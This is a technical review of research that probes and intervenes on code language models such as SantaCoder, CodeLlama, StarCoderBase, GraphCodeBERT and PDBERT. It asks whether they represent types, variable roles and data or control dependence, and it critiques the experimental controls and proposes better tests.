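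The task is closer to spell-checking than to semantics, though Karmakar and Robbes present it as a semantic test. `itn` isn't a type in Java, regardless of which variable follows it or what value that variable gets. A short script that looked for scrambled versions of Java's eight primitive type names would catch nearly every case. This makes BERT's score less surprising, because a model of English can also represent a word as unusual.

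A test of type inference would use code with valid names but mismatched types. In `String s = 0;`, each token is valid Java, but the compiler rejects the line because 0 is an `int`. To detect this error, a probe needs information about how the declared type relates to the value.

### Three questions about one call

Gorgone and Carcassi designed TypeProbe to test for that kind of information. They generated 90,000 programs, ranging from one-line functions to code with conditionals and loops, each in Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The three versions of a program use different random names and values, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which names go with which types.

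Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them, with part of the function's name missing. This is the paper's example in unannotated Python, with a question mark for the gap:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The two functions always take different types of input, so only one of them fits. Here it is `f_a`, because `len` doesn't work on a number. Gorgone and Carcassi trained a separate linear probe for each of three tasks:

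- **Argument type:** what is the type of n? The answer is `int`.
- **Result type:** what is the type of y? The answer is again `int`.
- **Function choice:** which function belongs in the gap? The answer is `f_a`.

The two type tasks have eight possible answers: string, boolean, integer, floating-point number, and a list of each. All three probes use the same hidden state from SantaCoder or CodeLlama, taken just before the model fills the gap. In the fill-in-the-middle format, the model has already processed the `(n)` that follows the gap by then. The CodeLlama scores below come from the corrected runs, in which the tokenizer no longer splits the gap marker. Gorgone and Carcassi found the splitting error after reviewers suggested that tokenization might be a problem.

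The table gives selectivity for probes trained and tested on the same form of code. The random-label probes score at chance, so accuracy is approximately selectivity plus 12.5 percentage points for the type tasks, or plus 50 for function choice.

| Task | Maximum | Model | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 87.5 | SantaCoder | 87 | 86 | 85 |
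| Argument type | 87.5 | CodeLlama | 87 | 86 | 84 |
| Result type | 87.5 | SantaCoder | 83 | 79 | 40 |
| Result type | 87.5 | CodeLlama | 91 | 83 | 44 |
| Function choice | 50 | SantaCoder | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| Function choice | 50 | CodeLlama | 50 | 47 | 12 |

CodeLlama's 91 for result types in Java is above the maximum of 87.5 that the paper gives. Either the random-label probe did worse than chance in that case or the number is a misprint.

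The probes do well on all three tasks when the code has type annotations, but the annotations make the two type tasks easy. The Java example contains the lines `int n = 666;` and `int y = f_?(n);`, which state both types. The high scores show that the models carry this information to the gap, which takes some processing but no type inference. Unannotated Python does test type inference, and there the scores differ across the three tasks.

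### Literals that show the type

A probe on unannotated Python identifies the argument's type about 97% of the time. In the example, though, the line `n = 30328` shows the type almost as plainly as an annotation would. The number is a literal, a value written out in the source, and a literal's form shows its type. Quotation marks indicate a string, a decimal point indicates a floating-point number, and `True` can only be a boolean. A square bracket indicates a list, and the first element shows what kind of list.

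Randomising the values stops a probe from learning that 30328 is an integer, but it doesn't remove this cue, because every other integer is also a run of digits. The random-label control doesn't address the cue either, because the control probe would perform at chance whether the real probe used the literal's form or the type.

The score therefore has a modest explanation. The gap is at a different position from the literal, so the model must have moved something about the argument there. That could be an abstract type, or it could be some feature of the token `30328` that marks it as a number. Programs in which the literal and the type disagree would help to separate these explanations:

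| Assignment | Type of n | Type suggested by the literal |
|---|---|---|
| `n = 30328` | int | int |
| `n = 30328 / 4` | float | int |
| `n = str(30328)` | str | int |
| `n = 30328 > 500` | bool | int |
| `n = len("abc")` | int | str |

A probe that relied on literals would get only the first of these right. This test would still leave some shortcuts, since `str(` and `>` are also cues. A stricter version would get the value from a function defined elsewhere in the program, so that nothing on the line showed its type.

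TypeProbe's result-type task is close to that stricter version. In unannotated Python, y has no literal, and its type depends on which function fits and what that function returns. Selectivity drops to about half of what it was for the argument. We would expect this drop if literals accounted for much of the selectivity for the argument, but the result-type task is also harder in other ways, so the missing literal may not explain all of it.

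### Guessing between two return types

Even the result-type scores of 40 and 44 may not require the model to work out which function fits. Suppose a probe could tell what types the two functions return but had no idea which one the program calls. If the two types were always different, it could pick one at random and be right half the time, for a selectivity of 37.5. If the types were drawn independently from the eight, they would match in one program out of eight, and the probe's accuracy would be

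1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.5625,

which is a selectivity of 43.75. SantaCoder's 40 and CodeLlama's 44 are almost exactly in this range. In the paper's example, both functions return an integer, so the probe wouldn't have to choose at all.

The function-choice scores support this explanation. In unannotated Python, the probe picks the right function about 54% of the time for SantaCoder and 62% for CodeLlama, compared with 50% for guessing. Gorgone and Carcassi kept the tasks separate partly to catch cases where a probe gets the result type right but the function wrong.

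To guess between the two return types, the probe would still need some information about what each function returns. The task was meant to test a stronger ability, typed function application, which means inferring a function's output type from its signature and input.

A linear probe can miss information that is present, but here there is reason to think that the hidden states lack it. A decoder predicts its next token by applying essentially a linear classifier to its last hidden state. If the functions are always called `f_a` and `f_b`, as in the published examples, then a linear probe on the last layer of a model that usually filled the gap correctly should do about as well as the model. Gorgone and Carcassi probed every layer and found scores near chance, so the models probably couldn't solve the task. The paper doesn't report how often the models fill the gap correctly, which would show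 whether they could.

Second, the probes trained on unannotated Python score higher on other kinds of code than on unannotated Python itself. CodeLlama's function-choice probe scores 12 on unannotated Python but 29 on both Java and annotated Python. SantaCoder's scores 4 on unannotated Python, 16 on Java and 25 on annotated Python. CodeLlama's result-type probe rises from 44 to 74 when the test programs have annotations. These probes had learned to detect a relevant signal, and that signal was stronger when the source stated the types.

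### From one language to another

Gorgone and Carcassi also tested each probe on the forms of code it hadn't been trained on. They had a precedent for expecting some transfer, because Lucchetti and Guha's steering experiments suggested that models use a shared mechanism to predict types in different languages. These are the selectivity scores for the probes trained on Java and on unannotated Python:

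| Trained on | Tested on | Argument, SantaCoder | Argument, CodeLlama | Result, SantaCoder | Result, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | annotated Python | 68 | 77 | 70 | 45 |
| Java | unannotated Python | 64 | 73 | 15 | 4 |
| Unannotated Python | annotated Python | 86 | 83 | 54 | 74 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 73 | 47 | 53 | 45 |

Argument types transfer fairly well. The first probe in the table was trained on Java programs that state the type of every variable, and it reaches 64 and 73 out of 87.5 on unannotated Python. A probe that relied only on words like `int` would fail there, because the declarations don't contain them, so this one must also rely on something the two languages share.

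Result types transfer much less well from Java to unannotated Python, with a selectivity of 15 for SantaCoder and 4 for CodeLlama. This makes sense if the Java probe mostly reads the declared type of y, which the unannotated program doesn't have.

The paper's abstract concludes more broadly that type representations shared between languages emerge even from untyped code. The main evidence is the last row of the table, where probes trained on code without type annotations still work on Java. But only the probes' training data was untyped. The models had learned from large amounts of Java, in which declarations state the types, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop these representations from untyped code alone.

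Both languages also write integers as digits and strings in quotation marks, so a probe that recognised the form of the argument's literal would transfer between them without any common representation of types. Lists are the best evidence against this explanation because they look different in the two languages, `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. Gorgone and Carcassi report that SantaCoder's probe for result types still distinguishes most list types after transfer, with somewhat more confusion among list types and among numeric types. CodeLlama's probe predicts `int` too often after transfer.

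On unannotated Python, the probes often predict that a value is a list more reliably than they predict the type of its elements. Surface cues could produce this pattern. If a function ends in `return [x]`, the brackets show that it returns a list, but the element type is the type of `x`, which may depend on the call.

### Names that contradict the type

In a further test, Gorgone and Carcassi gave each variable a name that contradicts its type, choosing the wrong type at random. The integer `n`, for example, might become `var_str` or `var_bool`. They also renamed each function to contradict its return type. They then used the probes they had already trained on programs with ordinary random names.

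For argument types in unannotated Python, CodeLlama's selectivity fell from 84 to 61 (accuracy from about 97% to 74%) and SantaCoder's from 85 to 76 (accuracy from about 98% to 89%). Selectivity for result types fell to 32 for both models. Selectivity also fell when the types were declared. In Java, where the program still contains `int`, argument-type selectivity fell from 87 to 74 for CodeLlama and from 87 to 71 for SantaCoder. The largest drop, from 77 to 36, was for CodeLlama's Java probe on annotated Python.

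The probes did far better than chance even when the names were misleading, so they don't depend on names alone. It is less clear that the names distorted the models' representations of types. A probe trained on annotated code can learn to respond to words like `int` near a variable, and the new names put such words in positions where they had not appeared in the probe's training data. The probe could then make mistakes even if the model's representation of the type were intact. SantaCoder's results fit this explanation, since its scores fell by 16 or 17 points on code with declared types and by only 9 on unannotated Python, but CodeLlama's score on unannotated code fell by 23. Testing names that agree with the type, or contain unrelated words, would show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar style of the names.

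Misleading names seem to blur the distinction between similar types more than they replace one type with another. SantaCoder's probe mostly misclassified integers as floating-point numbers, CodeLlama's did the reverse, and list types became harder to tell apart. Strings were comparatively stable. If the probes relied only on the names, an integer called `var_str` would be classified as a string, and the errors for integers would be spread evenly over the seven wrong types.

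### Declared types in Python, Java and Go

In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo reported type representations shared between programming languages in three general-purpose language models, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. Gorgone and Carcassi later wrote that, as far as they knew, earlier work on code models hadn't directly studied such representations.

Using generated programs in Python, Java and Go, North and colleagues first looked for attention heads in which a variable's name always gives its largest attention weight to the word that states the variable's type. Each model had heads that did this in all three languages, even though the languages put the type in different places. The researchers then trained probes at the variable's name, after the layers containing these heads.

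For Llama 2 and GPT-J, every probe had an accuracy of at least 0.95, including on languages it hadn't been trained on. Pythia's probes had perfect accuracy on the language they were trained on and between 0.72 and 0.99 on the others.

These programs declare their types, so the result concerns how a model links a variable to its written type. It doesn't show that the model can infer a type that the program leaves out. The probes are small neural networks with a hidden layer a quarter the size of the input, and the paper has no random-label control to measure how much they could learn on their own. The transfer between languages is harder to attribute to the probe alone, because a probe that had learned only Python's syntax would not be expected to work on Go.

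North and colleagues next set the heads' output to zero. The Python probe's accuracy on Python fell from 1.00 to 0.55 for Llama 2, 0.30 for GPT-J and 0.44 for Pythia. The Java probes were much less affected on Java, with accuracies of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98. These heads therefore carry much of the type information that the Python probe uses, but the Java probes must have another source, perhaps the syntax of the declaration. Some of the loss may also come from general damage to the hidden states, since the study doesn't test the effect of zeroing an equal number of other heads.

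### Values that may be missing

TypeProbe covers four basic types and lists of them. Gorgone and Carcassi leave richer types to future work, such as subtypes or the rules in Rust about which part of a program owns a value. One richer property that researchers have studied is nullability, which is whether a variable may hold no value at all. Python represents a missing value as `None`:

```python
x = None
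if n > 10:
    x = n
print(x)
```

The last line may print a number or `None`, depending on n. Someone who looks only at the nearest assignment to x would wrongly conclude that x is always a number. The first assignment can also reach the last line, so determining whether x may be `None` partly requires tracking data dependence.

dmodel's *how language models understand nullability* describes a set of 15 short programs that test whether models can complete code containing such values. Models learned to satisfy many of the Python type checker's requirements within a small part of a program before they could follow nullability through the whole of it. dmodel also trained a probe to tell whether a variable may be `None` at the point where the program reads it, and found that an internal representation of nullability develops as models get larger and train for longer. The order in which the abilities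 appear resembles the gap in TypeProbe between an argument's type, which is visible nearby, and a result type, which depends on code elsewhere.

### Comparing probes with the text itself

TypeProbe lacks a baseline that predicts types from the source text without a model. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) includes a text-only baseline in its study of a related property, the role a variable plays in a program. A "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, like a loop counter. A "gatherer" accumulates values, like a running total. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. A loop counter and a running total can both be integers, so the type doesn't determine the role.

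Vasson and colleagues used Joern to label eleven roles in real code. They paired each variable that had a role with a similar variable that didn't, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration, which gave 4,238 test pairs. They used two versions of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, all of which are more recent than SantaCoder and CodeLlama.

Linear probes had an average precision of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. They beat two classifiers that used only short runs of characters, one from the variable's name and the other from the code up to the point being probed. But the margin was sometimes small, as for most-wanted holders, where the code classifier reached 0.90 and the probe 0.95. Without the classifier's score for comparison, a reader could easily credit the model with much more than that 0.05 difference.

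The next test changed what the variable does and kept its name. Take this search for the smallest value in a list:

```python
for x in arr:
    if x < min:
        min = x
```

Without the condition, `min` would only hold the latest value, though nearly all of the text would be the same. On 1,698 pairs of original and edited programs, the probes gave the original a higher score 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the code classifier and 50% for the name classifier. But at the thresholds Vasson and colleagues had set for a yes-or-no answer, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables, so much of the score must come from parts of the program that the edits didn't change.

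Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones in this study lowered the probes' AUC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. TypeProbe's misleading names had a much larger effect, but misleading names add a false cue as well as removing the real one.

The position where the probe read the hidden state made a large difference. When Vasson and colleagues read it at the variable itself in the original code, the probes ranked the original above the edited version only 50% to 59% of the time at one of the layers they tested. When they read it at the end of the statement, the figure was 79% to 92%. In an assignment, the variable usually comes before the expression that determines its new value, so a decoder's hidden state at the variable can't reflect that expression. TypeProbe avoids this problem by reading the hidden state at the gap.

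## Changing hidden states to test whether the model uses what probes find

TypeProbe's classifiers can predict an argument's type from a model's hidden states, but only an intervention on those states can show whether the model uses that information. Ablation removes the contribution of an attention head or another component, usually by replacing its output with zero or its average. Patching runs the model on two inputs and copies a hidden state from one run into the other. Steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state. The input and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the intervention.

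Any large disturbance to the hidden states may change the output, even if the model does not use what the probe found. A random vector or a random set of components is therefore a useful control. The size of the intervention also matters. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP layers in models such as CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder to find the components behind their handling of syntax. It ablated 12 components and then 40, and found that the number affects which abilities seem to depend on only a few components.

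The direct evidence about types comes from pretrained code models. Most of the direct evidence about data dependence comes from a small purpose-built model and from general language models. There seems to be no direct evidence about control dependence.

### Steering a model back to the right type

In their 2024 preprint, Lucchetti and Guha tested the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase. They took real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker, removed one type annotation and had the model fill it in. When the model got the type right, they edited the rest of the program, without changing its meaning, until the model predicted the wrong type. The edits rename variables or types, or delete other annotations. In one example, renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` changes the model's prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type it made up.

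Each program then yields two prompts with the same correct answer, x⁺, which the model gets right, and x⁻, which it gets wrong. If A_ℓ(x) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer ℓ, the steering vector is the average difference over the set D of such pairs:

v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ (A_ℓ(x⁺) − A_ℓ(x⁻)).

Lucchetti and Guha added this vector to the last token's hidden state on edited programs from other files. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they did so at layers 10 to 14. The model gets every test prompt wrong without steering, so accuracy starts at zero. With steering, it rises to the following levels:

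| Edits | Python, steering vector | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steering vector | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| All kinds of edit | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Even a random vector corrects 10% to 31% of the errors. This may be because Lucchetti and Guha stop editing each prompt at the model's first error, which probably leaves many prompts close to the point where the model's answer changes.

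The steering vector works very well for renamed types but does only slightly better than the random vector for renamed variables. In TypeScript, the difference for variables is about 16 of 539 prompts, which could be chance. In Python it is about 54 of 773, which is probably a real but small effect. The 7-billion-parameter model's steering vector outperforms the random vector more clearly on renamed variables (0.20 against 0.11 in Python and 0.26 against 0.09 in TypeScript), but it still fails to fix about three quarters or more of the errors.

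Lucchetti and Guha also steered the smaller model in each language with vectors from the other language. For renamed types, the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the Python errors, and the Python vector corrected 77% of the TypeScript errors, about as many as each language's own vector. Transfer was weaker when the programs contained all kinds of edit. Accuracy with the other language's vector was 0.27 in Python and 0.34 in TypeScript, compared with 0.36 and 0.51 with the language's own vector. For renamed variables, the Python vector reached only 0.20 in TypeScript, less than the random vector's 0.26.

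The preprint judges these accuracies by comparing steering with fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on the task. Fine-tuning on Python programs with renamed types matched the steered model's accuracy within one pass over the data. But steering works best for this combination of language and edit, so the result doesn't show that steering would match fine-tuning on renamed variables.

Lucchetti and Guha's November 2025 version drops this comparison and adds three models, CodeLlama Instruct 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. Across the five models, steering corrects 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors caused by all kinds of edit, and up to 80% of those caused by renamed types. Steering almost always does better than putting two worked examples in the prompt, but this result somewhat favours steering because it uses the steering vectors' best performance for each model,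 language and edit, on test sets of only 100 prompts each.

### The task or the type

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which Python and TypeScript share and which the edits fail to activate. The tests give good support for part of this, because every program in a test gets the same vector but the correct types differ. The preprint limits each type to 25 appearances per dataset, and the published version limits it to four per test set. A fixed vector can't contain the right answer to each prompt, so the model must be getting the type from the edited program.

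This also means the vector probably doesn't represent a particular type. The preprint suggests that the edits stop the model from identifying the task as type prediction, and that steering restores this ability. A vector that encoded only "a type belongs here" could transfer between languages even if the model computed the type differently in each. The transfer results are therefore better evidence for a shared representation of the task than for a shared representation of `int` or `str`.

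The vector could also cancel a side effect of the edits. It contains whatever the edited prompts have in common, including odd names like `Type0` and `__tmp0`, and Lucchetti and Guha test each vector on the same kind of edit they built it from. Most of the models had also seen the original files during training, so part of the difference between original and edited prompts may be familiarity. Building a vector from renamed types and testing it on deleted annotations would help separate these explanations.

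The weak result for variable names matters because names are the most obvious shortcut. A model could predict `dict` because a variable is called `config`, regardless of how the program uses it. Renaming the variable removes that cue, and a fixed vector can't restore it, so a weak result is likely if many of the original predictions depended on names. However, the test includes only programs where renaming led to an error, so it overrepresents such predictions. In many other programs, the models may infer types from usage.

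Some of the remaining errors are also minor, because the test accepts only the original annotation, while a vaguer type such as `any` often passes the type checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering was less effective where more of the model's original mistakes passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Steering can therefore correct a type that fails the type checker more easily than make a vague type precise.

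None of this directly tests whether the models use the information that type probes find. To test that, a researcher could take the directions that TypeProbe's classifiers use to separate integers from strings, swap only the hidden state's components along those directions between two programs, and check whether the model then writes `str` instead of `int`.

### Following assignments in a model trained for it

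For data dependence, there is an experiment of this kind, but on a model that had never seen ordinary code. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a decoder with 37.8 million parameters on generated programs. Each has 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable. A shortened program in the same format would be:

```text
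d = 2
e = d
a = 1
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The answer is 1, which the model can find by following c back to b, then to a, then to the number. Each step follows a def-use edge. The trained model was right on more than 99.9% of new programs, which had chains of up to four assignments.

To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 1 to 7, and ran the model on both versions. They then copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the changed run into the original run. If the answer became 7, that hidden state must have carried the number. Copying the hidden states of tokens on the right-hand sides of the assignments in the chain often changed the answer in this way. In the example, the number would move from the `1` to the `a` in `b = a`, then to the `b` in `c = b`, and finally to the question. A few attention heads, mostly in layers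 6 to 9, copy the number along the chain.

Wu and colleagues next used linear classifiers to find the parts of the hidden state that predict the number and the variable's name, and swapped only those parts between programs. The swaps had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names, so the information the classifiers found does affect this model's answer.

A different probe on the same model tried to read the values of all the variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, it got only 31% of the assigned variables right and the complete set right 9% of the time. It probably failed because the values are spread across lines, with each line's hidden states holding the value of that line's own variable, and the model picks out the right line at the end. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the model tracks only the assignments it needs.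 But the question comes last and this is a decoder, so the hidden states on earlier lines can't depend on which variable the question will ask about.

The account of the model's method is still incomplete. When the number is on the first line, the model often sends it straight to the end instead of following the chain, a shortcut it learned early in training. In chains of four assignments, patching could trace the number only through the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. The model also did well on chains of up to 13 assignments, too many for layers 6 to 9 to follow at one step per layer.

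The task leaves out much of what makes data dependence hard. The programs have no branches, and in the published examples each variable is set once, so finding the right assignment only requires matching names. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to follow def-use chains, but not that CodeBERT or StarCoder learned to.

### Variable tracking in pretrained models

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, studied how LLaMA-13B, a general language model, does arithmetic with variables whose values are in the prompt. They looked for components that copy a variable's value to the last token. Patching in these components' activations from a prompt with a different value should change the answer to match, but patching them in from a prompt with a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, should leave the answer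 unchanged.

Out of 1,640 components, Davies and colleagues found nine attention heads and one MLP layer that mostly passed both tests. The answer changed as intended in 84% of cases on the first test and remained correct in 82% on the second. The same components worked for multiplication, which the researchers had not used to find them. When they searched using only the first test, they found ten largely different components. These scored 93% on that test but 11% on the second, so the first test alone would have made the search look successful. Those components probably carry the finished result instead of the variable's value.

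*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) also patched general language models, but to study how they connect entities with their attributes. According to Wu and colleagues' review of the paper, large enough models in the Pythia and LLaMA families mark an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, which researchers can transplant between tasks. Models could connect a variable with its value the same way, but a program can give a variable a new value at any point.

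Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched CodeLlama and other models in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote 45 short Python programs and made two altered versions of each. In one, they changed a comment or name to contradict the code (for example, it says "odd" where the code tests for even numbers). In the other, they changed the code instead. CodeLlama predicted the output correctly for 89% of the original programs but only 44% and 42% of the two altered sets. Across all four models tested, many wrong answers matched the misleading words.

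They then patched one token at one layer at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other version's answer, where 1 is all the way. At the altered token, the median best score was 1.01, typically around layer 2. This is almost guaranteed, because replacing the only token that differs, before information from it has reached other tokens, turns one prompt into the other. A high score at the last token in the late layers is unsurprising for a similar reason. A more informative result is the median best score of 0.52, around layers 10 and 11, at a few tokens between the altered token and the last one. In one example, this token was the `0` in a test for even numbers. Information about the altered part of the program therefore passes through particular tokens on its way to the answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether it follows def-use edges.

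### From readable to usable

Chen and colleagues study something closer to data dependence in a pretrained code model. Some of their Python programs update a variable several times in a loop, and others make the same updates in separate statements. Each update replaces the variable's previous value, so matching names isn't enough to find the answer.

A linear probe could read the answer in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B an average of 10.7 layers before the model could produce it from a copied hidden state. This gap can never be negative, because Chen and colleagues count the copied state as right only at layers where the probe is also right. On their separate measure, the probe was first right at the same layer as the copied state or earlier in 74% of programs, but not in the other 26%. The average also leaves out programs for which the two methods were never right at the same layer. A lucky guess at an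 early layer could lengthen the gap too, but Chen and colleagues report stable results when they require correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

Their other interventions test whether the early information can affect the output. In some programs, the probe could read the answer but the two methods never succeeded at the same layer, and the model didn't settle on any digit in its late layers. For these programs, they took the first hidden state from which the probe could read the answer and copied it into the last few layers. This corrected 22% to 38% of the cases, depending on the kind of program. Among programs the model had already solved, 84% to 100% stayed correct after the same intervention. So at least some of what the probe reads is information that the model's own layers can use but normally don't.

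The model also failed in the opposite way on some programs, reaching a usable answer at an earlier layer and then losing it. Copying the hidden state from that layer into a later one restored the correct answer in 48% of these cases on average.

Chen and colleagues also examined why the model does better on loops than on the equivalent separate statements. In programs that update two variables together, they copied the outputs of two late MLP layers from the loop version into the other version. This closed 83% of the gap in the model's preference for the correct answer and corrected 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying outputs from a random program closed 30% of the gap and corrected none. But the two versions have the same answer, so the copied outputs may just contain the correct digit. A random program with the same answer would be a better control. Even if the effect is specific to the matching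 program, it involves how the model strengthens an answer in its late layers and is only weak evidence of how it tracked the assignments earlier.

### Control dependence

No published study seems to have changed a code model's hidden states to test for control dependence. Lucchetti and Guha leave control flow to future research, and Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest conditions and loop bounds as targets for their method. Chen and colleagues include programs with conditionals, but their interventions concern the final answer and don't isolate the link between a condition and the statements it controls.

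The closest experiment uses rules in a prompt instead of program code. *Test, then Route* (2026) gives language models eight examples and a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat". A model has to test the condition and then send the right word to the output. The study finds a clear asymmetry between these two steps. However, the rule only selects one of two words, while a condition in a program determines whether a statement runs, and that statement may affect others much later.

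A researcher could run a direct test with the six-line function from the start. Suppose the prompt first sets n to 20. The function then returns 20 if the condition is `n > 10` and 0 if it is `n > 30`. Line 4, `s = n;`, has the same text in both versions, so any difference in its hidden states must come from the condition. The researcher could copy those hidden states from the second version into the first at a middle layer, then ask the model for the final values of s and t. If the model uses them to represent whether line 4 runs, its answer for s should change from 20 to 0, while its answer for t should stay "ok".

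## Training models on dependence labels, and asking models in a prompt

A probe may score poorly because that kind of network can't learn to compute dependences from source text, or because ordinary training did little to teach it. Training a network on the dependence labels helps to separate these explanations by showing how much a network of that kind can learn to compute. Researchers can also ask a model in a prompt which parts of a program depend on which, without using its hidden states.

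### GraphCodeBERT's data-flow tasks

Guo and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT on 2.3 million functions in six languages. Its input consists of a comment, the code and a list with one entry for each occurrence of a variable. An entry can attend to another entry only if it gets its value from that one, and to a code token only if it stands for that token. To enforce this, they add a matrix M to the usual attention formula:

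softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V.

M is 0 for permitted pairs and −∞ for all others, so the others get an attention weight of zero. In the six-line Java function from the start, the entry for s on line 6 could attend to itself, to the entries for s on lines 2 and 4, and to the token s in `return s;`.

Besides predicting masked tokens, the model has two tasks that use this graph. In edge prediction, Guo and colleagues pick 20% of the entries, cut their edges to other entries and have the model restore them. The predicted probability of an edge between entries i and j is

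p = σ(hᵢ · hⱼ),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In node alignment, they cut the links between 20% of the entries and the code, and the model predicts which token each entry stands for.

Edge prediction is nearly an edge probe, because it trains the model to give connected occurrences vectors with a large dot product, which a bilinear probe can compute directly. Node alignment then links the entries to the code tokens whose vectors a probe takes as input. GraphCodeBERT's lead in Troshin and Chirkova's data-flow experiment is therefore expected from its training.

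It is less clear how much data-flow analysis the tasks teach. Guo and colleagues sample equal numbers of edges and non-edges, and few of the randomly chosen non-edges join occurrences of the same name, so the model can do much of the task by matching names. The dot product is the same in both directions, so it can't show which occurrence supplies the value. The model also gets the rest of the graph as input when it restores the few missing edges. Liu and colleagues point out that GraphCodeBERT needs a program's data-flow edges as input even after training, so it mainly learns to use a graph that another tool has extracted. A probing study that gives GraphCodeBERT only source code leaves out part of its normal input.

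A later model, SemanticCodeBERT, keeps these tasks and also predicts each node's type and its role in the computation (*Pre-training Code Representation with Semantic Flow Graph for Effective Bug Localization*, 2023). "Type" is broader here than static type, since the labels include `IfCondition` as well as `int` and `double`.

### PDBERT: dependences from source text alone

Liu and colleagues trained PDBERT to predict dependences without a graph as input. It has CodeBERT's architecture and started from CodeBERT's trained weights. They trained it on about 1.9 million C and C++ functions, with labels from Joern.

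For control dependence, PDBERT averages the token vectors of each statement, passes the result through a small layer and scores every ordered pair of statements with a bilinear layer:

P(j depends on i) = σ(hᵢᵀ W hⱼ + b).

W is a learned matrix, so the score can differ between the two directions. For data dependence, the model applies the same kind of formula to pairs of tokens. An input of 512 tokens has 262,144 such pairs, nearly all without a dependence, so a model could get most of them right by always predicting "no edge". Liu and colleagues therefore computed the training loss only on pairs in which both tokens were part of identifiers. They included pairs with different names because they wanted the model to learn to recognise matching names by itself.

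They tested PDBERT on new functions of up to 512 tokens, this time counting all pairs. The scores are F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R:

| Lines in the function | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 99.91 | 97.59 |
| 11 to 20 | 99.82 | 96.35 |
| 21 to 30 | 99.44 | 95.28 |
| more than 30 | 99.23 | 94.31 |

PDBERT also works on incomplete functions, which Joern can't analyse without manual help. PDBERT's F1 for data dependence was between 95 and 97 when it received only the first 5 to 30 statements of a function.

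Because the test includes every pair, matching names is not enough for a score like this. On the six-line function, a rule that links each occurrence of a name to all later ones finds all four def-use edges but adds two false ones, for an F1 of 80. A better rule links each read of a variable to the nearest assignment to it above. It adds no false edges but misses the one from line 2 to line 6, for an F1 of 86. This rule would do better in code with fewer branches, so some of PDBERT's score could come from something like it. The control-dependence score is less surprising, since nesting reveals most control dependences, and Liu and colleagues don't report early exits separately.

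### What PDBERT implies about CodeBERT

PDBERT, a 12-layer network the same size as CodeBERT, can compute most of Joern's dependences from the text, so the architecture doesn't explain CodeBERT's modest probe scores.

Training PDBERT changed the weights throughout the network, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged, so the result doesn't show that CodeBERT's own hidden states contain the dependences. Liu and colleagues don't report a direct comparison, which would train the same bilinear layers on the same functions with CodeBERT frozen. The closest available result is from Ma and colleagues' probe, whose best MCC for data dependence in C and C++ was 0.628. That probe learned from far fewer programs and classified pairs of whole statements, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much PDBERT's training added.

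Liu and colleagues also trained a version of PDBERT on the same functions with masked tokens only, then fine-tuned both versions to detect security flaws. Adding the dependence tasks raised F1 from 44.65 to 48.38 on one dataset and from 55.99 to 59.41 on another, and raised accuracy from 65.52% to 67.61% on a third. This is some indirect evidence that training like CodeBERT's doesn't fully make dependences easy to use, because if it did, the extra tasks should have helped less. But the gains are small, and flaw detection depends on much besides dependences.

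As with the probes, PDBERT's scores measure agreement with Joern, mistakes included.

### Labels where names don't help, and where they do

Compiled code has no variable names to match. *NEUDEP* (Pei, Geng and colleagues, 2022) predicts whether two machine instructions can access the same location in memory. In one example, an instruction reads from the address `rax+0x8` and a later one writes to `rbp+rbx`. These are the same address, but recognizing this requires following the arithmetic in between. An earlier neural network, trained only on code, got this pair wrong.

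Pei and colleagues first trained their model to fill in hidden parts of instructions and of the values those instructions produced when run. It had to predict, for example, the result of a subtraction. They then fine-tuned it to predict memory dependences from the code alone. The model was 1.5 times as precise as the best earlier method and 3.5 times as fast. Neural networks can therefore learn some dependences that aren't evident from names, though this model had a purpose-built architecture and far richer training data than CodeBERT.

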